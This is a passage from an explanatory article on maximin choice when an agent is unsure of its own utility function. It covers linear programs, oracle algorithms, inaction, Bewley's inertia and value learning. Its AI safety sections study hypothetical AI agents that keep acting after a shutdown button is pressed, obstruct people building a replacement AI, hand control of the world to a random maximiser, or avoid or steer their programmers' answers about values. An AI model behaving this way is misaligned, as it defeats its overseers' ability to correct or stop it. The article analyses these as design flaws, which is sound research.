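so h = 10(1 − m) and c = 9m. Her expected utility is h under v1 and c under v2, and the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at m = 10/19. Both are then about 4.74. Dividing m by h + m gives 0.1, so she moves with a probability of 10% in each year that she is still at home.

She could get the same frequencies by tossing a weighted coin once, moving immediately with probability 10/19 and otherwise staying forever. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that every policy, even one that uses the past, has the same frequencies as some policy that depends only on the current state. The yearly version also avoids part of the trouble with coins. While she is at home, the future looks the same as it did at the start, so if she counts only future years, she will find the 10% chance optimal every year. She could also hedge without a coin by working at home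 for six years and then moving, which has a worst case of about 4.69.

A linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints, so some maximin policy randomises in at most K − 1 states, or one state in the worker's case. A solver also returns a weight for each of the K reward functions, and their average under these weights is the least favourable utility. For the worker, the weights are 9/19 on v1 and 10/19 on v2, and staying for ever and moving immediately are equally good under that average.

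### What ordinary planning methods miss

When the reward function is known, a planner can choose the best action in each state separately, given the values of the states that may follow, and the resulting policy is optimal from any starting state. This method fails under maximin because the same unknown reward function applies in every state, so a bad result in one state can offset a good one in another.

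Grand-Clément illustrates this with two states and a discount factor of zero, so only the first action counts. The rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In the first state, one action pays 1 − t and the other pays −1. In the second, the agent can take a sure 0 or an action that pays 2t − 1. An agent that knows it will start in the second state takes the sure 0, since t might be zero. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it plans to take the risky action half the time in the second state, because that action pays more when the first state pays less. This guarantees an expected reward of 1/4.

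The linear program also assumes that the agent observes states and actions but not its rewards. An agent that sees its rewards might learn which candidate utility function is its own (see Section 7). McMahan and colleagues point out that planning for such observations turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve.

### When the utility set has too many corners

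The program has one variable for each state-action pair plus one for t, and one constraint for each state plus one for each corner. Computers can solve very large programs of this kind, but the number of corners can become unmanageable. If 30 unknown rewards each lie between 0 and 1 and must add up to 15, the set has more than 155 million corners, even though 60 inequalities and one equation fully describe it.

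Duality removes the need to list the corners. Suppose the agent knows only a list of inequalities about its rewards, such as those from the comparison questions in Section 2, written as

$$\sum_{s,a}M_j(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\ge\;b_j \qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,J.$$

The agent can multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight y<sub>j</sub> and add the results. If the weights satisfy Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>M<sub>j</sub>(s, a) = μ(s, a) for every state and action, the left side of the sum is the policy's expected utility, so the policy is worth at least Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>. The largest such lower bound equals the policy's exact worst case, by the duality theorem of linear programming. The agent can therefore choose μ and y together to maximise Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>, subject to these equations and the flow constraints. The new program has one extra variable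 for each inequality instead of one constraint for each corner.

Sets with curved boundaries needn't be harder to handle, even though they have infinitely many corners. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves that when only the rewards are uncertain, a computer can find the maximin policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds if the computer can also minimise any linear function over each state's set of possible rewards in polynomial time. When these sets are ellipsoids, the problem becomes a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

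McMahan and colleagues instead use a fast ordinary planner as a subroutine. Their single oracle algorithm keeps a short list of policies. In each round, it finds the opponent's best mixture of reward functions against the listed policies, uses the planner to find the best policy against that mixture, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the planner returns a policy already on the list. In the career example with x3 at 2, if the list starts with x1, the opponent picks v2 and the planner returns x2. Against x1 and x2, the opponent picks the equal average, and the planner can't improve on the two careers already listed. The algorithm then mixes them equally and never adds x3.

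The double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of reward functions and, each round, adds the one that is worst for the agent's current mixture of policies. Each round also gives two bounds on the final maximin value. The lower bound is the worst-case value of the agent's current mixture, and the upper bound is the best value the planner can achieve against the opponent's current mixture of reward functions. The agent can therefore stop early, knowing that it gives up at most the gap between the two.

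McMahan and colleagues tested both algorithms on a robot that had to cross a room without being seen by a hidden sensor. On a grid of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the linear program directly took 8,713 seconds, while the double oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds. The gap was this large partly because the computer ran short of memory on the larger programs. On the smallest problem, with 32 placements, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds. The double oracle algorithm's advantage depends on its lists of policies and reward functions staying short, and McMahan and colleagues accept that it would be slower than the direct method if it ended up listing all of them. All these methods require known transition probabilities; Section 10 covers algorithms that learn from experience instead.

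## When does a maximin agent act, and when does it do nothing?

Under status quo normalisation, a maximin agent never chooses a policy that loses under any candidate utility function, because doing nothing is worth zero under all of them (Section 3). It prefers acting to doing nothing only when some policy gains under every candidate. If a policy gains under some candidates and breaks even under others, its worst case is zero, so the agent is indifferent between that policy and doing nothing.

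Multiplying a candidate utility function by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether the agent has a reason to act, though it does affect which policy the agent picks.

### Trading one good for another

Suppose a town planner cares about income and parkland but doesn't know how to weigh them. Each of her candidate utility functions gives weight w to a unit of income and 1 − w to a unit of parkland, and the town's present amounts count as zero. A project would add 3 units of income and remove 1 unit of parkland. It changes utility by

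$$3w-(1-w)\;=\;4w-1,$$

so she is willing to accept it only if every w in her set is at least 1/4.

Now suppose w may be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The project's worst case is −0.6, at w = 0.1. The reverse project, which gives up 3 units of income for 1 of parkland, changes utility by 1 − 4w and has a worst case of −1.4, at w = 0.6. The planner refuses both. With a single weight, she would want one of the two projects unless the weight were exactly 1/4.

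Randomising doesn't help her either. If she carries out the project with probability p and its reverse with probability q, the expected change is (p − q)(4w − 1), which is negative for some w unless p equals q. If they are equal, the lottery is worth zero under every candidate, so the rule ranks doing nothing equally with tossing a coin to choose between the project and its reverse.

She may accept two projects together that she would refuse separately. Suppose a second project removes 1 unit of income and adds 1 of parkland. It changes utility by 1 − 2w, which is −0.2 in the worst case, so she refuses it. But the two projects together add 2 units of income and leave parkland unchanged, which raises utility by at least 0.2 under every candidate. The bettor in Section 1 accepted his two bets as a pair for the same reason. A planner who considers each proposal on its own will miss such improvements.

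### How a larger set leads to paralysis

Adding a candidate utility function to the planner's set can lower a policy's worst case but never raise it, so she finds fewer exchanges acceptable as the set grows. Her lowest w determines how much income she demands for giving up a unit of parkland, and her highest w determines how much income she will pay to gain one.

| Range of w | Least income she demands for 1 unit of parkland | Most income she gives up to gain 1 unit of parkland |
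|---|---|---|
| 0.35 only | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 to 0.9 | 99 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 1 | No amount is enough | Nothing |

In the last row, she refuses every exchange and accepts only changes that reduce neither good. The gap between the two columns resembles the gap between people's selling and buying prices, which is discussed in Section 8.

A maximin agent may do nothing even when its candidate utility functions don't sharply disagree. Suppose each candidate independently has a 90% chance of favouring a given project. Ten candidates will all favour it about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time.

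If the candidate utility functions include both v and −v, every gain under one is an equal loss under the other. No policy then has a worst case above zero, so no policy does better than inaction. This can also happen when no two candidates are opposites. Suppose one candidate values only income, another values only parkland, and a third counts a unit of either as a loss of 1. If a project changes income by a and parkland by b, its values are a, b and −a − b. These sum to zero, so they can't all be positive.

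By the minimax theorem (Section 5), the agent has no positive reason to act exactly when some function in its convex utility set ranks doing nothing at least as high as every other policy. For three candidates with values a, b and −a − b, this function is their equal average, which is zero everywhere. For the planner choosing between the first project and its reverse, it is the candidate with w = 1/4. The agent can therefore lack a positive reason to act even when each original candidate ranks some change above doing nothing, because a weighted average of the candidates may not.

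### Taylor's proposal for a low-impact AI

Some AI safety researchers see this reluctance to act as an advantage. Armstrong and Levinstein (*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, 2017) look for a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal were simple or dangerous. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope that such an AI would avoid drastic changes just because they are large.

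Jessica Taylor, whose post on the AI Alignment Forum supplied the career example, proposes to achieve this with the maximin rule. Her AI chooses the policy

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(X)\mid O;\pi\big].$$

V contains one function for each set of values that the designers think might be correct. Each function is shifted so that shutting down immediately has expected utility zero. O is a set of observations that the designers program into the AI so that it can tell which possible world it is in.

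Without O, the AI might accept a loss in one world in exchange for a gain in another. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in world A or world B. One policy changes v1 by +10 and v2 by −4 in world A, and v1 by −4 and v2 by +10 in world B. Before learning which world it is in, the AI expects this policy to gain 3 under each function, so it adopts the policy. If the designers live in world A, they lose 4 as measured by v2. An AI that knows it is in world A calculates a worst case of −4 and shuts down.

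The guarantee thus holds only relative to what the AI knows. Taylor wants the AI to have all the information its designers have, but she doesn't expect them to write down everything they remember. She also worries that an AI that draws poor inferences from its observations would be dangerous for the same reason. Even the value of shutting down is hard to calculate, since it depends on things like whether people will later build an AI with good values. A detailed O also makes it harder for the AI to learn its values from later observations (see Section 7).

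Taylor accepts that the AI may be unable to do anything but shut down, for example if the set V of candidate utility functions contains both some v and −v. The AI would at least not reduce expected utility under any candidate.

### Armstrong's satisficer

Taylor compares her design to Stuart Armstrong's "limited satisficer". A satisficer is usually an agent that stops searching once it finds a good enough option. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, uses the word more loosely for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world. Among other things, he wants the agent's existence to have little effect on the expected value of v, for many different functions v that other agents might be maximising.

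In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tries to build this agent with a designer and a verifier. The designer wants to maximise u − v but doesn't yet know u or v. It designs a satisficer, which will later receive u as its goal. The verifier wants to maximise εu + v, for a small positive ε, and can veto the design. Both want u to be high. The designer doesn't want the satisficer to raise v, and the verifier won't allow it to lower v. Since the designer doesn't know v, it has to produce a satisficer that leaves almost every possible v roughly unchanged.

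Taylor's maximin AI may raise every candidate as far as it can, whereas Armstrong's satisficer should neither raise nor lower them. In a comment on his post, Taylor suggests a simpler version, in which one agent maximising εu + v and another maximising εu − v can both veto the satisficer. Suppose the satisficer would change the expected value of u by Δu and that of v by Δv. It passes both vetoes only if

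$$|\Delta v|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\Delta u.$$

The set {v, −v} would paralyse a maximin agent, but here the small reward for u leaves room to act.

Taylor doubts that this would protect human values if none of the functions v comes close to them. Armstrong replies that an AI would have to kill or neutralise people to destroy their values on a large scale. That would make v much easier to maximise, since nobody would be left to resist, so the verifier would count it as a large change. Taylor answers that the AI could get around this by picking a function v at random and giving control of the world to an agent that maximises either εu + v or εu − v. By adjusting the odds between the two, it could keep the expected value of almost every v the same. The world would still very probably be run for some purpose far from human values.

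The planner's coin toss between a project and its reverse is a small version of the same gamble. Both designs limit changes in expected value, but large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in expectation.

### Adding a goal

A maximin AI that only avoids losses has little reason to do anything useful. Taylor therefore considers adding a small term for a utility function u that the designers favour:

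$$\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(X)\mid O;\pi,u\big]+\min_{v\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[v(X)\mid O;\pi,v\big]\Big).$$

The extra u and v after the semicolons allow the observations and outcomes to depend on which utility function is correct.

Shutting down makes the second term zero. The AI prefers another policy only if the gain in u makes up for the policy's worst loss. If the policy raises the expected value of u by Δu, its loss under any candidate is therefore at most εΔu. Suppose u counts the planner's units of income. Her first project raises u by 3 and has a worst case of −0.6, so she accepts it if ε is above 0.2. A thousand such projects would gain 3,000 units of income and could lose 600 under the candidate with w = 0.1. Because the limit on losses grows with the gain in u, the designers must also cap u to cap the total loss.

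The added term also makes cancelling gambles more attractive. A gamble worth zero under every candidate would otherwise be only as good as shutting down, but with the term, the AI strictly prefers it if it raises u.

Taylor hoped that this version would respond to a shutdown button. If users are less likely to press the button when u is correct, a press is evidence against u, and the AI should become more cautious. This works only if the AI already treats a press as evidence and O hasn't made that evidence irrelevant.

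Even then, the AI might not shut down. Suppose that, by the time someone presses the button, its pursuit of u has put v1 at 2 and v2 at −1. Shutting down would have scored 0 at the start, before the AI had changed anything, but now its worst case is −1. A further project that lowers v1 by 1 and raises v2 by 1 would bring the worst case up to 0, so the AI carries on to repair the damage. Taylor thinks this could be quite dangerous, because the designers may not trust the AI's calculations enough to let it continue.

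### Wrong candidates and difficult ones

In *All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, jimrandomh raises two objections to Taylor's proposal. The first concerns a candidate utility function that was included by mistake. If the AI predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a new AI without that candidate, it might try to stop them, or alter the new AI so that it serves the mistaken candidate too.

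Taylor replies that the status quo already includes people building the later AI. This argument requires V to contain the later AI's utility function. That function's zero point then reflects what the later AI would achieve, so obstructing the later AI would count as a loss. The rule protects the function's expected value, not the later AI itself. If altering the later AI lowers that expected value by 1 and the maximin AI can raise it by 2 in some other way, the rule permits the alteration.

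The second objection is that the AI could devote all its effort to one candidate that scores much lower than the others. Taylor answers that setting every candidate's value at the status quo to zero mostly prevents this, but concedes that one candidate may be much harder to raise above zero than the rest. For example, suppose a day's work raises v1 by 10 or v2 by 0.1. A maximin AI with one day spends 99% of it on v2, which leaves both functions at about 0.1. Dividing the day equally would have raised v1 to 5 and v2 to 0.05.

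jimrandomh suggests a rule that starts out closer to adding up the candidates and approaches maximin as the AI gains resources. A comment on Taylor's post suggests a soft minimum, which Armstrong also considers for his satisficer. If the n candidates give a policy the values a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>, one common version is

$$-\frac1\beta\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta a_i}\Big),\qquad \beta>0.$$

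The soft minimum is close to the average when β is small and close to the minimum when β is large. With β = 1 in the example, the AI spends 47% of its single day on v1 and the rest on v2, which raises v1 to about 4.7 and v2 to about 0.05. If it has 100 days, it spends only 1.4% of them on v1, close to the maximin share of 1%. This is the behavior jimrandomh asked for.

Using the soft minimum also removes the guarantee against losses. Suppose the planner's only candidates are w = 0.1 and w = 0.6, under which her first project is worth −0.6 and 1.4 respectively. With β = 0.5, the project's soft minimum is about 0.16, so she accepts it despite the possible loss. The formula also gives each listed candidate equal weight, so listing one twice can change the decision, which cannot happen under maximin.

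### Bewley's inertia

A theory that the economist Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986 leads to a similar kind of inaction without taking a minimum. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) describes a person with one utility function and a convex set of probability distributions. She prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution, so her preferences are incomplete. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it.

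The planner's numbers also apply to a bet on rain, with w as the probability of rain. A bet that pays 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't has an expected value of 4w − 1. If w may be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, Bewley's agent refuses both the bet and its reverse.

Maximin and Bewley's theory differ when several options beat the status quo. In Section 3's version of the career example, where the present job counts as zero, the maximin agent chose x3 with probability 80% and x2 with probability 20%. An agent who applied Bewley's conditions to v1 and v2 could choose that mixture, x3 for certain, or many other mixtures. Bewley's theory requires only that the choice beats the status quo and that no other option beats it under every candidate utility function. Bewley thinks this indeterminacy may be a real feature of decisions.

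A maximin agent's inertia follows from its rule and its zero point. Bewley says openly that his is an extra assumption, which is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He offers three versions:

- A person who meets an opportunity she had given no chance of arising keeps to her plan unless changing it is an improvement under every distribution.
- A person who makes a plan for her whole life, and foresees that new opportunities may arise, plans to use them only when they are an improvement. Bewley proves that a plan of this kind can be undominated, provided the new opportunities are independent of the rest of her life.
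- A person who can't plan for everything makes approximate plans and changes them only when she sees an improvement.

Inertia also protects her from a money pump, a series of trades that returns her to where she started with less money. If she chose arbitrarily between options she couldn't rank, she might pay to swap A for B, then move to C and back to A. With inertia, she moves only to an option that is better under every distribution, so she can't end up worse off than she started.

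In the first version, whatever the planner accepts becomes her new status quo, while Taylor's zero point stays fixed. Suppose her town receives 2 units of income as a gift and can then exchange 1 of them for 1 unit of parkland. Under Bewley's rule, she refuses, because the exchange changes utility by 1 − 2w, which is negative at w = 0.6. Under maximin with the original zero, she makes the exchange as a hedge, because keeping the whole gift is worth 2w, or 0.2 in the worst case, while exchanging half of it gives a total utility of 1 whatever w is. Bewley describes the same contrast in insurance, where people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would readily buy a policy, while his own agents might not trade at all.

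A maximin agent that reset its zero after each step would also refuse the exchange. In the shutdown example, it would stop when someone pressed the button, because the repair project loses 1 under v1 compared with stopping then.

Ortoleva, in *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, derives inertia like Bewley's from axioms on how an agent's preferences vary with its status quo. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports experiments in which people favoured the status quo when exactly one of the two options had unknown probabilities, whichever option it was. Bewley's theory doesn't predict this pattern, and the paper suggests that people may keep the status quo partly because the two options are so unlike each other.

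## Can a maximin agent learn its values and keep to its plans?

An agent that assigns probabilities to its candidate utility functions learns by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of the candidates that best predicted its observations. A maximin agent has no such probabilities, but it can still learn if its candidates predict different observations, because it can then choose a policy that depends on what it observes.

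Taylor illustrates this by adding a signal to the career example, in which x1 is worth 5 under v1 and 0 under v2, x2 is worth the reverse, and x3 is worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the agent sees either o1 or o2. If v1 is its utility function, it sees o1 with probability 0.75, and if v2 is, it sees o2 with probability 0.75. For a person, the signal might be how much they enjoyed a trial week at work. The maximin rule becomes

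$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,v}\big[v(X)\big],$$

where v now determines the probabilities of the observations as well as the utilities. Taking x3 regardless of the signal guarantees 3. Taking x1 after o1 and x2 after o2 gives the agent the right career with probability 0.75, whichever candidate is correct, so this policy is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under both. No policy guarantees more, because none has a higher average over the two candidates.

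The agent doesn't need a probability for v1, only the probability of each signal under each candidate, and it can be unsure even of that. If the signal is right with probability r, following it is worth 5r, which beats x3 when r is above 0.6. An agent that knows only that r lies between 0.65 and 0.9 will therefore follow the signal, with a guarantee of 3.25. More signals raise the guarantee. With r = 0.75, following the majority of three independent signals guarantees about 4.22, and following the majority of eleven guarantees about 4.83.

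### Why the agent changes its mind

Suppose the agent plans to follow a single signal and sees o1. Both candidates are still in its set. If it now applies the maximin rule again, it takes x3, because the worst case of x1 is 0 and that of x3 is 3. It would do the same after o2. An agent that reapplies the rule after the signal therefore always ends up with 3, although its original plan was worth 3.75 under both candidates.

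Bayes's rule doesn't help if the agent applies it to every possible starting probability. Maximin over v1 and v2 is equivalent to maximin over every probability q that v1 is correct (Section 1). Seeing o1 raises a q of 0.01 to about 0.03, but it also raises some smaller q to 0.01, so the updated probabilities still run from 0 to 1, even after a thousand signals. In *Knightian uncertainty*, a post that rejects the maximin rule for unknown probabilities, So8res complains that such agents must play defensively forever, however favorable their circumstances turn out to be. This is true of an agent that updates every q, but not of one that keeps to its original policy.

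A narrower range of probabilities allows some learning. If q starts between 0.2 and 0.8, one o1 signal moves the range to 0.43–0.92. The worst case of x1 is then 2.14, so the agent still takes x3. A second o1 raises the lower end to 0.69 and the worst case of x1 to 3.46, so the agent switches to x1. But if it gets only one signal, it still abandons a plan worth 3.75.

### When the agent already knows too much

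Information that the agent has from the start can block learning in the same way. Taylor's low-impact AI evaluates policies given a set of observations O that its designers program into it (Section 6). If O already includes the signal o1, the AI starts in the same position as the agent that re-solves its problem, so it picks x3.

O can also make later signals useless. Suppose the signal is the designers' answer to a question, and O describes the designers so fully that the AI can predict their answer without knowing which candidate is correct. If it expects o1 with probability 0.75 under both candidates, following the signal is worth 3.75 under v1 but 1.25 under v2, so it again picks x3. Leaving information out of O lets the AI learn from the signal again but weakens the guarantee against losses, and Taylor sees no clear way to have both.

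### Keeping to the original policy

The simplest solution is for the agent to choose a policy at the start and carry it out. To do this without binding itself, it can keep a record of what its plan would have achieved if it had made a different observation. After o1, it multiplies each candidate's utility by the probability of o1 under that candidate, then adds the plan's contribution from o2, which is 0.25 × 0 = 0 under v1 and 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under v2.

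| Choice after o1 | Total under v1 | Total under v2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The agent takes x1, as planned, but it needs the record of the other branch to do so. If it only multiplied utilities by the probabilities, x1 would be worth 3.75 under v1 and 0 under v2, x2 would be worth 0 and 1.25, and x3 would be worth 2.25 and 0.75. It would then maximise its worst case by taking x2 with probability 6/11 and x3 otherwise. Evidence for v1 would push it towards the career that suits v2, because scaling down a candidate's positive utilities makes that candidate more likely to give the lowest value.

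Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by AI alignment researchers, uses this kind of record more generally. It is mainly about agents that are unsure of their environment, which may be too complex to model exactly. Each hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves Knightian uncertainty about the rest. The agent chooses the whole policy with the best worst case, and the update rule ensures that it still wants to follow that policy after each observation. If its set of hypotheses is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as any correct hypothesis guarantees.

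An agent that keeps to the policy gets 0 if v2 is correct and the signal misleads it, whereas x3 would have given it 3. The agent must also count value in situations that it knows did not occur, which someone who cares only about what can still happen will find strange. The method also doesn't cover signals that the agent never foresaw.

### Discarding implausible candidates

An agent can instead drop any candidate that predicted the evidence badly, for example one that gave the observations less than half the probability that the best candidate gave them. After o1, the ratio is 0.25/0.75, or one third, so the agent drops v2 and takes x1. With a cutoff of a tenth, it drops v2 only after seeing o1 three more times than o2.

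This agent needs no record of what might have happened, but its cutoff is arbitrary, and once it drops a candidate, it ignores how bad its choice could be under that candidate. Suppose x1 is worth −100 under v2 instead of 0. Following the signal is then worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −21.25 under v2, so an agent that compares whole policies would take x3. The agent with a cutoff of a half still takes x1 after o1, because it drops v2 without considering the size of the possible loss.

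### Enlarging the set so that plans stay consistent

A third approach changes the set so that re-solving never overturns a plan. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) develops this approach for the sets of probability distributions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Each distribution combines the chances of the next observation with the beliefs that would follow each observation. A set is rectangular if combining the chances from one member with later beliefs from any other members always gives a member of the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that agents who satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage keep to their plans exactly when their set is rectangular and they update each member by Bayes's rule.

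Their main example of the difficulty is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent thinks the chance of drawing blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, and a bet on "red or green" has a worst case of 1/2, so the agent prefers the first. It then hears whether the drawn ball is green. If it is, both bets win and the agent is indifferent. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 0.4 and the chance of blue is at least 1/3, so the agent now prefers "red or green". The agent therefore stops preferring its original choice whatever it hears.

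Enlarging the agent's set to the smallest rectangular set removes the conflict, but the chance of red then ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case probability of "blue or green" falls to 4/9, so the agent prefers "red or green" from the start. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic here. They find consistency natural when beliefs concern one step at a time, as with a price that rises at each step with a probability in a fixed interval. A set that is rectangular for one order of observations may not be rectangular for another.

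Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, recommend a similar enlargement for combining expert opinions. They add imaginary experts until the group's opinions form a rectangular set, which protects the decision maker from sure regret.

The same mathematics applies to utilities, but using a rectangular set can make learning worthless to the agent. In Taylor's example, each candidate comes with its own predictions, so each is a joint belief about the signal and the correct utility function. The smallest rectangular set containing both also contains the belief that v2 is correct whenever the agent sees o1 and v1 is correct whenever it sees o2. Under that belief, following the signal is worth 0. The agent therefore plans from the start to take x3, and its plans are consistent because it expects to gain nothing from the signal.

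An agent could choose a more useful rectangular set by stipulating, for example, that v1 has a probability of at least 0.65 after o1, and v2 a probability of at least 0.65 after o2. It would then follow the signal, with a guarantee of 3.25, but maximin was supposed to let it avoid assigning probabilities of this kind to its values. Rectangular sets are better suited to an agent whose tastes may change independently at each step than to one with a single unknown utility function.

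Other cautious rules face similar restrictions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a condition like rectangularity for a rule that weighs the possible probability distributions instead of using only the worst. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that planning one step at a time also restricts how an agent's caution can vary. Under a standard assumption, adding the same amount of utility to every result must not change the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

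### Free information and sure losses

Agents that re-solve their problem can not only miss an opportunity but also give up utility to avoid information. Suppose x3 is worth only 2 under both candidates, and a fair coin decides whether an employer offers the agent x1 or x2. If the agent must accept or refuse before seeing the coin, it accepts, because the coin flip is worth 2.5 under both candidates. If it sees the coin first, it refuses either offer and takes x3. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 units of utility to avoid seeing the coin before deciding.

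The same agent can lose for certain. It starts with x3 and pays 0.3 to exchange it for the coin flip, which leaves it with 2.2 in the worst case. The coin selects x1 or x2, each of which has a worst case of 0 before the payment, so the agent pays another 0.3 to get x3 back. It then has x3 again but has lost 0.6, whichever way the coin lands and whichever candidate is correct.

A similar trick works with the urn. If winning is worth 1, an agent with a bet on "red or green" will pay 0.1 to exchange it for "blue or green". If it then learns that the ball isn't green, it will pay 0.05 to change back. If the ball is green, both bets win, so the exchange gains it nothing. Either way, the agent ends up at least 0.1 worse off than if it had kept its first bet.

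An agent that foresees its second exchange can refuse the first. It then loses nothing but keeps an option worth 2 when it could have had 2.5. An agent that chooses a whole policy and keeps to it avoids both problems, since it accepts the coin's result. It never chooses a policy that is worse than some alternative by a fixed amount under every candidate utility function, because the alternative would have a higher worst case. These arguments are therefore objections to re-solving rather than to ranking policies by their worst case.

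So8res's objection in *Knightian uncertainty* is about forgone gains rather than sure losses. He asks the cautious agent, "Why ain't you rich?", because it refuses bets that make others money. In his most extreme example, a tennis match has already finished, and the agent thinks its probability for one player's victory should be either 0 or 1. He claims it would refuse a bet at billion-to-one odds on the player of its choice. That is true if it must name a player without randomising. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose, it has a one-half chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so a maximin agent that can randomise and keep to the result takes the bet.

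### Learning everything at once

The agents in Section 4 that value a gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent have a different attitude to information. They satisfy negative certainty independence, under which a sure sum never becomes more appealing by ceasing to be certain. Dillenberger (2010) proves that this axiom is equivalent to always weakly preferring to have uncertainty resolved all at once (*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*).

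His agents know the probabilities and evaluate a two-stage gamble by working backwards. They replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, then evaluate the first stage as if it paid those sums. They don't care when the uncertainty ends, as long as it ends in one step.

Under the two utility functions from Section 4, a 20% chance of $4,000, resolved at once, has a lowest certainty equivalent of $535. Suppose instead that the agent first learns whether it has passed a stage with a 25% chance of success, and if it has, faces an 80% chance of $4,000. The overall odds are the same, but the agent values the second stage at $2,904, using the exponential function, and then values a 25% chance of $2,904 at $513, using the power function. Splitting the gamble lowers its value by $22 because a different utility function gives the minimum at each stage. The loss can be much larger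 with more stages. Dillenberger shows that, for a broad class of preferences, dividing a lottery into suitable stages can bring its value as close as one likes to that of its worst prize.

He also proves that the axiom is equivalent to valuing perfect information at least as highly as any other information. Partial information can still be worth less than none. For example, an anxious student may want to know the final grade at once but would rather wait than hear the marks one question at a time.

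The agent that avoided looking at the coin doesn't contradict this result. Dillenberger assumes that more money is better and that replacing one part of a gamble with something the agent prefers improves the whole gamble. The career agent violates the second assumption. It prefers x3 to x1, but replacing x1 with x3 in the coin flip lowers the worst case from 2.5 to 1.

### Influencing what one learns

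An agent that learns its values from people may be able to influence what they tell it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) asks when it would gain by doing so. His agent maximises the probability-weighted average of its candidate utility functions, so it isn't a maximin agent. In his example, the agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmers which is good, and it will accept their answer.

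Suppose the agent predicts that, if it asks, it will be told that cakes are good. It will then bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which score 1.5 because it assigns a probability of one half to deaths being good. So it doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

The agent gains by steering because it can predict which way an answer would move its probabilities, yet it doesn't move them until it hears the answer. Armstrong removes the gain by requiring, for every candidate u, action a and fact h, that

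$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h,a)\big]\;=\;P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h).$$

The condition must hold conditional on any fact, as well as overall. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects its programmers to say that the harder one is good. Asking them leaves the overall probabilities at one half each but lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1. Given that deaths are easier to make, however, asking lowers the probability that deaths are good from one half to 0, which violates the condition.

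Armstrong also proposes a more direct method, which compensates the agent whenever its utility function changes. The compensation equals the expected utility the agent would have had under the old function if the change had failed, minus its expected utility under the new function. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, but it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present function.

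A maximin agent with the same two candidate utility functions behaves differently. If it doesn't ask, its best policy is to bake the cake with probability 3/4 and cause the deaths otherwise, which is worth 0.75 under both. If the programmers answer truthfully, asking guarantees 1, so it asks. If they would say "cakes" regardless of the truth, an agent that keeps to its policy ignores the answer and still gets 0.75. An agent that drops candidates after hearing the answer would bake the cake, which is worth 0 if deaths are good. If it foresees this, it avoids asking.

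None of these agents gains by making the programmers give a false answer, because each evaluates the result under both original candidates. An agent would gain if its score depended only on the candidate that the programmers endorse, because it could then raise its guaranteed score from 1 to 3 by getting them to say that deaths are good.

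## Do people choose as if unsure of their own utility function?

People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and most attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest instead, in their Cautious Utility model, that people are unsure how much things are worth to them and assume the worst in each trade.

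The model extends the lowest-certainty-equivalent rule from Section 4 to bundles of money and goods. It treats each option as a change from a reference point, such as what the person owns now, so changing nothing is worth zero.

### Buying low and selling high

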